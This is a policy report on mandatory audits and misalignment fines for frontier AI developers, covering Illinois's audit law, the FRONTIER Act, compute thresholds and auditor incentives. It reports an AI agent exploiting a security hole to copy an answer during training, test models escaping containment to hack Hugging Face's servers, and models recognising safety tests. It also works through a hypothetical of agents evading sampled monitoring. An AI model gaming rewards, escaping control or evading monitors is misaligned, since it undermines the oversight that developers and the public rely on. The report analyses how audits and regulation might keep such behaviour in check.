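# Mandatory audits and misalignment fines for advanced AI

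## What a mandatory audit and a misalignment fine are

A mandatory audit of an AI developer is a legally required examination. An outside body checks the company's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard and reports the results. A misalignment fine is a financial penalty that a public authority imposes on a company for building, using or releasing an AI system that was unsafe or pursued aims its makers did not intend.

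On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require audits of this kind, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The requirement applies to the larger developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers don't have to hire an auditor until January 2028. The term "misalignment fine" has no settled legal meaning and can refer to penalties with quite different triggers.

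### Misalignment

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), backed by more than 30 countries, has a slightly wider definition. In a passage quoted by the security association ASIS International, it says misaligned systems have goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users "or society more broadly". Under this definition, a system could do exactly what its developer wants and still count as misaligned. A regulator that adopted this wording would have to decide what society intends.

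In one OpenAI training run, for example, an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools rather than only answering questions) had to recreate a computer program. It exploited a security hole to get at the original program, copied the answer, and received a positive reward for completing the task. Rewards in training make the behaviour that earned them more likely, so the run reinforced a kind of cheating. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports the case, which came from OpenAI's investigation of a much more serious event. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI found evidence that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the break-in.

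None of this requires the model to be malicious. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* also warns that many of the most alarming examples of misalignment come from staged experiments, in which researchers give a model a goal and then add conflicting instructions, a threat of shutdown or a chance to escape oversight. The Hugging Face break-in also began in a test, but nobody had staged the attack on an outside company. Anyone who wants to fine misaligned behaviour has to say whether the fine covers both staged and unstaged behaviour.

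### What separates an audit from its neighbours

People in the field often use the words audit, evaluation and assessment interchangeably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An assessment involves evaluation, verification or both. An audit is a type of assessment in which a qualified party carries out a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to assure others that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards.

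Giving the agent that copied the program a thousand similar tasks and counting how often it cheats would be a model evaluation. An auditor might run that test or read the results, but would also want to know whether the company had promised to watch for cheating, whether anyone actually watched, what the training records show and who had the authority to stop the run. Brundage and colleagues insist on this organisation-wide view because risk arises from the interaction between software, hardware and management, and because a model can do harm before the company releases it. The Hugging Face incident supports the last point, since it happened during testing and one of the models involved was unreleased.

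Laws differ in how much they leave to the auditor's judgment. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own published safety framework. In an adequacy assessment, the assessor decides whether the safeguards are good enough, whatever the framework says. Illinois chose compliance audits, while the FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in Congress, provides for both.

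In a state inspection, public officials do the examining themselves. New York is building some capacity for this. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a new centre at Binghamton, a state university, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help a state office review the safety frameworks that companies submit.

A company that needs a licence may not act without one, whereas an audit by itself produces a report and leaves the developer free to carry on. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) treats licensing, auditing, registration and disclosure as four separate proposals, each with its own feasibility problems. Illinois's registration rule comes closest to a licence. From January 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a yearly disclosure statement and paying a fee, but the rule does not require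 any official to approve the model. The FRONTIER Act's licences go to the assessors, which the bill calls independent verification organizations, and not to the developers. Under a draft federal bill that Anthropic has circulated, the government could stop a dangerous model only by persuading a federal judge to halt it, as Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). That is nearly the reverse of a licence, because the government has to seek permission.

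Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard, usually one that buyers can rely on. The Illinois audit does not produce such a statement. The lead auditor signs to certify the audit's results, which may be bad.

These exercises also differ in who carries them out. In a first-party review, the developer examines itself. In a second-party review, the reviewer has a stake in the relationship, as when a customer checks a supplier. A third-party reviewer has no such stake. According to Brundage and colleagues, a company's own staff can see everything but have a conflict of interest (they describe companies as "checking their own homework"), while outsiders are more credible but often lack the access they need. Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may still pay the auditor, but the payment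 may not depend on the findings.

Third-party review can be voluntary. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) chose to bring in METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, to assess how its models had behaved. A mandate requires the developer to hire an outside reviewer even in years without an incident.

### Three meanings of "misalignment fine"

The fines that legislators have actually enacted are mostly penalties for breaking a procedural duty. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, five failures can cost a large developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million for each later violation:

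- failing to publish or transmit a required document
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about the company's framework
- failing to have the audit done
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to comply with the company's own framework

The last item is more than a procedural matter. If a framework promised that staff would review every training run in which agents exploit security holes, ignoring the copied program would be a violation, but only because the company had made that promise. A vaguer framework would have exposed the company to less liability.

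Under a misalignment fine, the authority would penalise a developer because its model deceived, cheated or escaped control, in a test or in ordinary use, even if the developer had met its paperwork requirements and nobody was hurt. The Illinois law doesn't go this far. If a model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, the developer must report it within 72 hours. The fine is for failing to report, not for the deception. The definition also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. Such an exclusion is sensible because a fine for whatever turns up in testing would fall hardest on the developers that test most.

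In the remaining sense, a misalignment fine is a penalty for harm done. An injury or loss triggers it, and the fine would presumably grow with the harm. Illinois does not have this kind of fine either. A catastrophe counts as a reportable incident there, and the maximum fine is $3 million per violation regardless of how many people die.

Harm penalties are fines paid to the state, unlike damages, which a court awards to the victim as compensation. In Illinois, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and the money goes into a state fund. The Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, but they can still bring claims under other laws. What a victim would have to prove is unsettled. *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, an Axios article, describes a dispute over whether developers should pay for any harm their agents cause (strict liability) or only when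 they failed to take reasonable precautions (negligence). Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful.

Lawsuits can also seek remedies other than damages and fines. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, calling the company a public nuisance. The suit asked the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the allegedly risky conduct. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

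Unlike a fine, a tax on risk requires no violation. A developer would pay in proportion to the danger its lawful activity creates, even if nothing had gone wrong. Illinois charges large developers a fee, but bases it on the cost of administering the law, so a company can't lower its fee by being more careful.

### Why the two instruments come together

The usual argument is about the expected fine, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance that the authorities detect and punish the violation. In an invented example, a developer can save $400,000 by skipping a safety check it promised to carry out, and the fine for skipping it is $1 million. If the chance of punishment is 10 percent, the expected fine is $100,000 and skipping the check is profitable. If a yearly audit raises that chance to 60 percent, the expected fine is $600,000 and skipping the check is no longer profitable.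 Raising the fine to $6 million and leaving the chance at 10 percent would also make the expected fine $600,000, so larger fines and better detection can partly substitute for each other.

The Illinois law connects audits to fines through the auditor's report, which must describe any material deviation from the requirements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the Attorney General. Because a developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework, the report can show a possible violation to the only official who can sue over it, though that official might not sue.

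Without audits, an enforcer depends on the developer's own reports, whistleblowers and disasters too large to hide. Even with audits, a developer can ignore the findings if there is no penalty. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers cannot change what companies do without other tools. This may understate what audits can do alone. Brundage and colleagues expect developers to invest in safeguards earlier when they know a review is coming, and they think customers and insurers would favour companies that pass. New York legislators are not relying on these predicted effects. Their proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would pair yearly outside audits with fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and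 $3 million a day for later ones, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

### From promises to a mandate

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, voluntarily promised the White House that they would have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts. The next year California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and tied some penalties to the cost of training a model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

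SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, was a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, but no outsider has to check the framework. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers had traded away safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The California law's limits showed within a year, when it did not cover the Hugging Face hack, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

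Illinois then added an audit requirement. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. The federal government has moved more slowly. The administration has largely favoured voluntary, industry-led safeguards, and the bipartisan bills that would mandate audits have not become law (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*).

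### Who wants what

Supporters of verified compliance take Illinois as their model. In *Show Your Work*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights defends the audit as relatively modest. It explains that the auditor checks developers against their own frameworks because experts still dispute how to measure safety. The Center accepts that this works only if those frameworks are concrete.

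But a company can comply fully with a weak framework, so another group wants licensed experts to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. This is the main idea of the FRONTIER Act (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, welcomed the bill as the start of a competitive market in verifiers. OpenAI also supports it.

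Others would rely on liability and insurance. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several suits against AI companies, told Axios that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much of what is needed while governments debate new rules. Insurance looks harder to arrange, since some insurers already exclude harm from AI. Brundage and colleagues think audits would give insurers the data they need to offer cover, so this approach may need auditors too.

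Some people also doubt that an audit can verify alignment at all, because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Fattahi (2026), in a briefing also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, notes that models are learning to tell safety tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want audits, concede that the two highest of their four levels of assurance are not yet feasible.

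The last group thinks the burden is too great, or at least premature. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Guha and colleagues describe auditing as effective but expensive, and recall the alarm over home-made pathogens in 2010, which came to little. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, who are lawyers at Skadden, point to a growing patchwork of state laws. Some people who are open to regulation also worry about the burden. A paper that Bogen co-wrote warns of "regulatory moats", rules that protect big companies from smaller rivals. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act try to address this worry by covering only developers that spend very heavily on AI.

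## Deciding who is audited and against what standard

Lawmakers have mostly decided whom to cover by copying one another. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law all set the threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations, which would take 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, about 116 days. All three laws reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lawmakers agree much less about what an outsider should check.

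### Frameworks and incident reports without an audit

Like California, New York requires developers to publish a framework and report incidents but doesn't require an outside audit. Some of the numbers differ. Levi and colleagues note that the New York law covers a model only if its computing also cost more than $100 million, and that the threshold for a catastrophe is 100 people in New York and 50 in California. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York and 15 days in California.

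Other states have tried to follow. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill, HB 286, that used the same compute and revenue thresholds. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it.

The enacted laws and the pending federal bill compare as follows.

| Law or bill | Who has the heaviest duties | People killed or seriously injured in a "catastrophe" | Deadline to report an incident | Outside review |
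|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over $500 million revenue a year | More than 50 | 15 days | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Over $500 million revenue a year | 100 | 72 hours | None |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Over $500 million revenue a year | More than 50 | 72 hours | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | More than 50 | 72 hours | Yearly compliance audit, plus an adequacy assessment at least every six months |

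### What an Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly kept the template and added a yearly audit. The audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first becomes "large", if that is later. The requirement to have a framework also begins on January 1, 2028, so the first auditors will examine frameworks that have only just become compulsory in Illinois. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the 30-day period for publication starts when the developer receives the report, so the first public report could appear late in 2028 or after.

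Anyone who looks up SB 315 can easily find the wrong text. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on May 19, has the same audit subsection as the enacted law but a longer definition of "frontier developer". Under two sentences that legislators dropped from the definition, a company that trained a model would not have been the frontier developer of a version that an unconnected company made from it. The company that made the new version would have been, if it met the definition.

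The enacted definition counts the original training run as well as any later modification. If a bank with $2 billion in revenue lightly retrains a huge open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, then on a broad reading the bank has trained a frontier model and must be audited every year. A court could well reject that reading because the bank supplied almost none of the computing. The dropped wording was also circular on this point, but it made clear that the original developer was not responsible for versions modified by others.

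The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters. Among them are:

- the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, and the mitigations it then applies
- its use of third parties to assess risks
- the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- risks from the company's own internal use of its models, including a model getting around oversight

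The list does not set a level of danger at which a developer must stop. The developer also has to explain how it reviews whether its mitigations are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. An auditor can therefore confirm that the review happened and that the right people did it, without having to agree with the outcome.

The audit covers more than whether a developer has kept its promises. The auditor examines compliance with the whole section of the Act that contains the framework duty, and that section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer announces that its safeguards make misuse for bioweapons "very unlikely", the auditor arguably has to consider whether the announcement is misleading, which comes close to assessing whether the safeguards work. The developer has a defence if it made the statement reasonably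 and in good faith.

The audit provision doesn't mention incident reporting, which is in a different section, but Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general. Legislators may have intended that wider scope, because the Act lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal law, and one condition for equivalence is an outside audit of incident reporting. An auditor who read the provision literally could still examine most of the subject, because the developer has to follow its framework, which must cover how it identifies and responds to incidents.

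Besides describing material deviations, the audit report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" and recommend improvements. The Act defines neither "substantially" nor "material", so two competent auditors could classify the same lapse differently. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The report also lists who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest, the methods, and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. Outsiders may find the section on methods the most useful, since it should show them whether the auditor spent, for example, a week reading documents or three months testing.

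The developer publishes a high-level summary along with the report, and may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows.

More surprisingly, the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, which administers the law, also get access to the report only "with redactions" when they request it. The Act exempts any unredacted audit report they hold from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected them to obtain one somehow, perhaps through a lawsuit. Ordinarily, though, the Attorney General will have to decide whether to sue based on a report that the potential defendant has redacted. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus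 five years.

### The FRONTIER Act's two tiers

Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, a frontier developer is "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Spending includes training, modification, security and evaluation.

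The choice of measure changes who gets audited. A start-up with a frontier model, $100 million in annual revenue and $2 billion in annual AI spending would escape the Illinois audit because its revenue is too low, but it would face the federal audit. A software company with a frontier model, $800 million in annual revenue and $200 million in annual AI spending would face the Illinois audit but not the federal one. If the worry is about who is pushing capabilities forward, spending seems the better measure, because revenue is more a sign of who can afford an auditor.

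The bill would require a large developer to have a compliance audit every year, starting a year after enactment. Much of the wording matches the Illinois Act. The federal audit is narrower in one way, because the auditor checks only whether the developer followed its framework. But the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill refers to, would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks and would have to review them every year. Illinois has no such requirements, so an auditor there accepts whatever level of safety the developer chose, provided the framework addresses the ten matters. If the Under Secretary set demanding requirements, a federal compliance audit would show much of what an adequacy assessment would.

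The July draft is muddled about redactions. One provision has the developer send officials a redacted copy of the compliance audit, but another has the developer send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

A very large developer would have to undergo the same yearly audit and retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) for an ongoing adequacy assessment. The IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's governance, risk monitoring and mitigations are good enough for both internal use and public release. It would decide how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months.

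Suppose an IVO delivers a critical report on March 1. The developer and the Under Secretary receive it simultaneously. The next steps are:

1. By March 15, 14 days after receiving the report, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommended corrections.
2. Within seven days of getting that reply, so by March 22 at the latest, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
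3. By March 31, 30 days after receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary its framework, a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion. By the same date it publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment.

The developer only has to describe its intended corrections within two weeks, which would be very little time to redesign a safeguard. These steps don't require it to make the corrections, although the Under Secretary could write regulations that do. If a qualified outsider thinks the company's response is too weak, the steps guarantee that an official knows within a month.

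AI can change a lot in six months, so the bill also provides for reports between the regular six-monthly ones. If the IVO concludes from new information that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to report this. The developer then has seven days to respond, and the IVO has another seven to judge the response. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident.

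The assessment duty would start a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with capacity to take on a client, or 90 days after a developer becomes very large, whichever is later. If no organisation earned a licence, no developer would need an assessment.

### How much risk is acceptable

The IVO would have to apply the bill's definition of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if it is enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

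The obvious way to apply this is to compare expected values. Write B for the expected yearly benefit of the model, p for the yearly probability of a catastrophe and L for the loss if one happens. The mitigation is acceptable when

B > p × L.

If B is $20 billion and L is $1 trillion, the developer passes as long as p is below 2 percent. (The bill doesn't actually require anyone to multiply, so an IVO might find some other way of taking probability into account.)

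Many people may find a 2 percent yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster rather high. If the model's benefits double to $40 billion, the tolerable probability also doubles, to 4 percent, so under this definition a more valuable model can be more dangerous and still pass.

The definition also compares total benefits with total risk, and ignores how much one more safeguard would reduce that risk. Suppose p is 1 percent, so that the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, and the developer could halve p by spending $50 million on better monitoring. The monitoring would cut the expected loss by $5 billion, a hundred times its cost, but the definition wouldn't require it because the benefits already outweigh the risk. The Hand formula, a common test in American negligence law, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. By that test, a company that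 skipped the monitoring would be negligent. The Under Secretary could perhaps close this gap when setting minimum requirements for assessments. The bill also gives no guidance on whose benefits count or how to weigh deaths against revenue.

### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and its text is changing. On July 23 the U.S. House of Representatives referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. In September MLex (2026) reported that it had not advanced. Trahan released a new section-by-section summary on November 19, which says stronger state laws would survive. The full text was still unreleased on November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the audit duties may change too.

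The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then lapse. The sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs in a Congress where Democrats hold both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will press for rules on frontier-model safety, but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain while Republicans hold the White House.

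An earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June, also provided for IVOs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. OpenAI supports the independent audits but has not endorsed the current bill as a whole, a company spokesperson told CBS News for *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

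New York legislators also have verification bills, S10373 in the Senate and A11636 in the Assembly. The state's two-year legislative session runs through the end of 2026, and a bill that has not passed both houses by then has to start again in January.

### Passing one standard and failing the other

Larkspur, an invented developer, is big enough to need both kinds of review. In its framework, it promises to give each frontier model a 200-question biology test before release and to add safeguards if the model scores above 80 percent. It also promises that staff will read a random 1 percent of the sessions in which its own AI agents work inside the company, looking for attempts to evade monitoring.

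The new model scores 74 percent. Larkspur releases it without extra safeguards, and staff read their 1 percent of sessions. A compliance auditor recalculates the score from the test logs, counts the sessions staff read and finds everything in order. A second auditor with the same records would almost certainly agree.

An assessor judging adequacy first asks why the threshold is 80 percent, and nobody at Larkspur can tell her. She has biologists work with the model for two weeks, and they find that it can coach beginners through laboratory steps that the written test didn't cover. She then calculates how likely the sampling is to catch agents trying to evade monitoring. If they try in five sessions a month, the chance that staff read at least one of those sessions is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5 percent. She puts the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and the loss at $500 billion, for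 an expected loss of $5 billion a year. That exceeds the model's benefits, which she values at $2 billion a year, and she fails Larkspur.

Her sampling calculation is solid, given the five sessions, but the 1 in 100 estimate is much less reliable. Another qualified assessor could read the same notes from the biologists and settle on 1 in 1,000. The expected loss would then be $500 million, and Larkspur would pass with the same safeguards. Probably no experiment could show which assessor is right. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

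The NYU Stern Center defends the Illinois approach by arguing that experts still dispute how to measure safety. This is a serious argument, because a company facing a fine, or a court reviewing one, can check whether staff read 1 percent of the sessions but can't check a probability that depends mostly on who estimated it. BSA, a software trade association, made a related complaint about timing. It told MLex that AI standards are still developing, and that California moved too quickly in September when it passed laws to set up a system for auditors and assessors.

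But compliance audits also give companies a reason to promise less. Suppose Larkspur had promised to read half the sessions but read only 40 percent. In a month with five evasion attempts, staff would have had a 92 percent chance of reading at least one. The company would be far safer, but its auditor would have to consider reporting a deviation, for which Illinois could fine it. Larkspur was legally better off promising 1 percent. It could even lower its promise to 0.1 percent. In Illinois it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, and an auditor could then find that it complied with the new version.

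Publicity might discourage this, because customers, journalists and rival labs can read a framework, and a published cut in monitoring would look bad. But somebody still has to notice that 1 percent is a weak commitment, and the compliance auditor has no duty to point it out.

The most promising fix is probably a minimum standard that is specific enough to check. If the Under Secretary required every framework to include monitoring with, say, a 90 percent chance of catching a stated number of evasion attempts, Larkspur's 1 percent would fail an ordinary compliance audit, and no one would have to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Regulators could set such a standard for monitoring sooner than for bioweapons risk, where experts agree less about what a good test looks like. Adequacy assessors would then judge the harder questions that remain. They should also have to publish the probabilities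 behind their conclusions, with a range, so that others can see whether a developer passed comfortably or only because its assessor was optimistic. The July bill requires a description of methods but has no explicit rule about probabilities.

### What the compute threshold leaves out

All of this applies only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. That threshold may already be failing to pick out the most advanced models, though it once looked like a reasonable way to do so. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier.

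The Illinois legislation and the FRONTIER Act both count compute from the initial training run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other significant modifications. If Kaplan's figures leave any of that out, some of the Claude models may be over the threshold after all.

Counting later training produces some odd results. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for a model's original run and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^25, so the model falls outside the law. Six months later, another 2 × 10^25 operations of training bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26, and the new version is a frontier model. If the developer had instead started afresh with better methods and reached the same ability with 5 × 10^25 operations, the new model would have been outside the law. Neither definition mentions the computing that goes into a larger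 "teacher" model whose outputs train a smaller one, so a developer could argue that this computing doesn't count.

Anthropic would probably still be audited. Kaplan wrote "most" models, and a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, even if it never releases that model. Anthropic's revenue is also far above $500 million. But an Illinois framework has to apply only to the developer's frontier models, and the transparency reports also concern only those models. A Claude model under the threshold could therefore be among the most capable in the world and still fall outside the compulsory part of the audit, unless Anthropic chose to write its framework more broadly.

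The incident reporting rules have the same gap. Illinois encourages developers to report critical incidents involving models under the threshold but doesn't require them to. If one of these models escaped its developer's control and people died, the developer would have no duty under this Act to tell the state.

A company that kept every model below 10^26 would have no audit duty, however much it earned or spent. The FRONTIER Act's spending tests don't change this, because they apply only to developers already over the compute threshold. The two texts also differ in tense. The federal bill covers an entity that "has trained" a frontier model, so one large model is enough to keep a developer covered. Illinois covers a person who "trains" one, so a company that had since moved to smaller training runs might argue that it is no longer covered.

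Outsiders would struggle to challenge a company that claimed to be under the 10^26 threshold. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing behind Claude models have typically been too high. The developer does the count, and an auditor who could check it is required only if the count exceeds the threshold.

The gap will probably widen. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability about sixfold each year. The Illinois law's first audits come roughly 18 months after its signing. At the estimated rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in July 2026 would take about 7 × 10^24 in January 2028. The estimate is uncertain and the rate may change. Developers will also use some of the savings for larger runs, so the biggest models may well stay above the threshold. But more and more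 models with abilities that worried legislators in 2026 will fall below it.

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, lets the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary is supposed to choose the level that best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the number. But if the Under Secretary concluded that the right level was 10^25, they couldn't set it there under the bill. The sponsors may have been thinking about cheaper chips, which will eventually let ordinary companies train past 10^26. That is a fair concern, but it doesn't explain why the bill should rule out lowering the thresholds. Illinois's law has no adjustment procedure, although the agency that administers it can recommend changes in yearly reports from 2029.

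Compute thresholds have two advantages. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, and nobody has to run a test that the model might recognise as a test. Lowering the threshold would keep those advantages but wouldn't help for long. At sixfold a year, a cut from 10^26 to 10^25 would help for about 15 months, and it would cover some older models that few people now consider dangerous.

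The EU's AI Act has a more durable arrangement. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, but the European Commission can also designate a model below that line if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. An American version would need a way to show equivalence. Ho and colleagues offer part of one by combining many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models of different ages. General ability isn't the same as danger, so a regulator would also want tests for particular risks such as cyberattacks. A simpler change would be to keep the 10^26-operation threshold as one way for a company to qualify, add heavy AI spending as another, and have the auditor examine the company's most capable models regardless of how much computation was used to train them.

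## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditor

In most audit systems, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both follow this arrangement. The auditor must therefore judge a customer that can hire a different auditor next year.

Illinois bans payments that depend on an audit's findings, which rules out a bonus for a clean report but still lets the developer consider the findings when deciding whether to renew the auditor's contract. Suppose an audit firm makes $1 million a year in profit from one AI developer. The developer renews the contract each year with a probability of 50 percent if the firm reports every problem it finds, and 90 percent if the firm is lenient. When the yearly chance of renewal is r, the expected number of further audits is r/(1 − r), so the strict firm can expect one more audit and the lenient firm can expect nine. Leniency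 therefore adds $8 million in expected profit, even though no payment depends on the findings. If a regulator had a 20 percent chance of catching the lenient firm, it would need a penalty of $40 million to cancel that gain.

In Illinois, an auditor who wants to be hired again next year can be lenient without lying, by deciding that an awkward lapse wasn't "material".

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) point out in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that a reputation for leniency attracts other clients, and that an auditor who has agreed on the conclusion in advance can save money by skipping the measurements. They also cite psychologists who think auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, even if they mean to be honest. These problems are probably worse in frontier AI, because an auditor with only a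 handful of possible clients can't easily afford to lose one.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factory pollution in the western Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 its High Court ordered highly polluting plants to hire private auditors to visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors for false reports.

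According to Duflo and colleagues, regulators, auditors and plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years, 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

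- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. The paper calls these visits backchecks.
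- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also measured a sample of the plants still under the old rules, so the researchers could check how accurate ordinary audits were. Auditors reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. If plants had been adjusting their boilers to just pass, the colleges would have found the same cluster, so the auditors were apparently making up numbers that wouldn't attract attention.

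Across all the pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so a few dishonest firms are unlikely to explain the old results.

About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, about 10 percent of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. Honest audits would presumably have reduced pollution less if nobody had acted on them.

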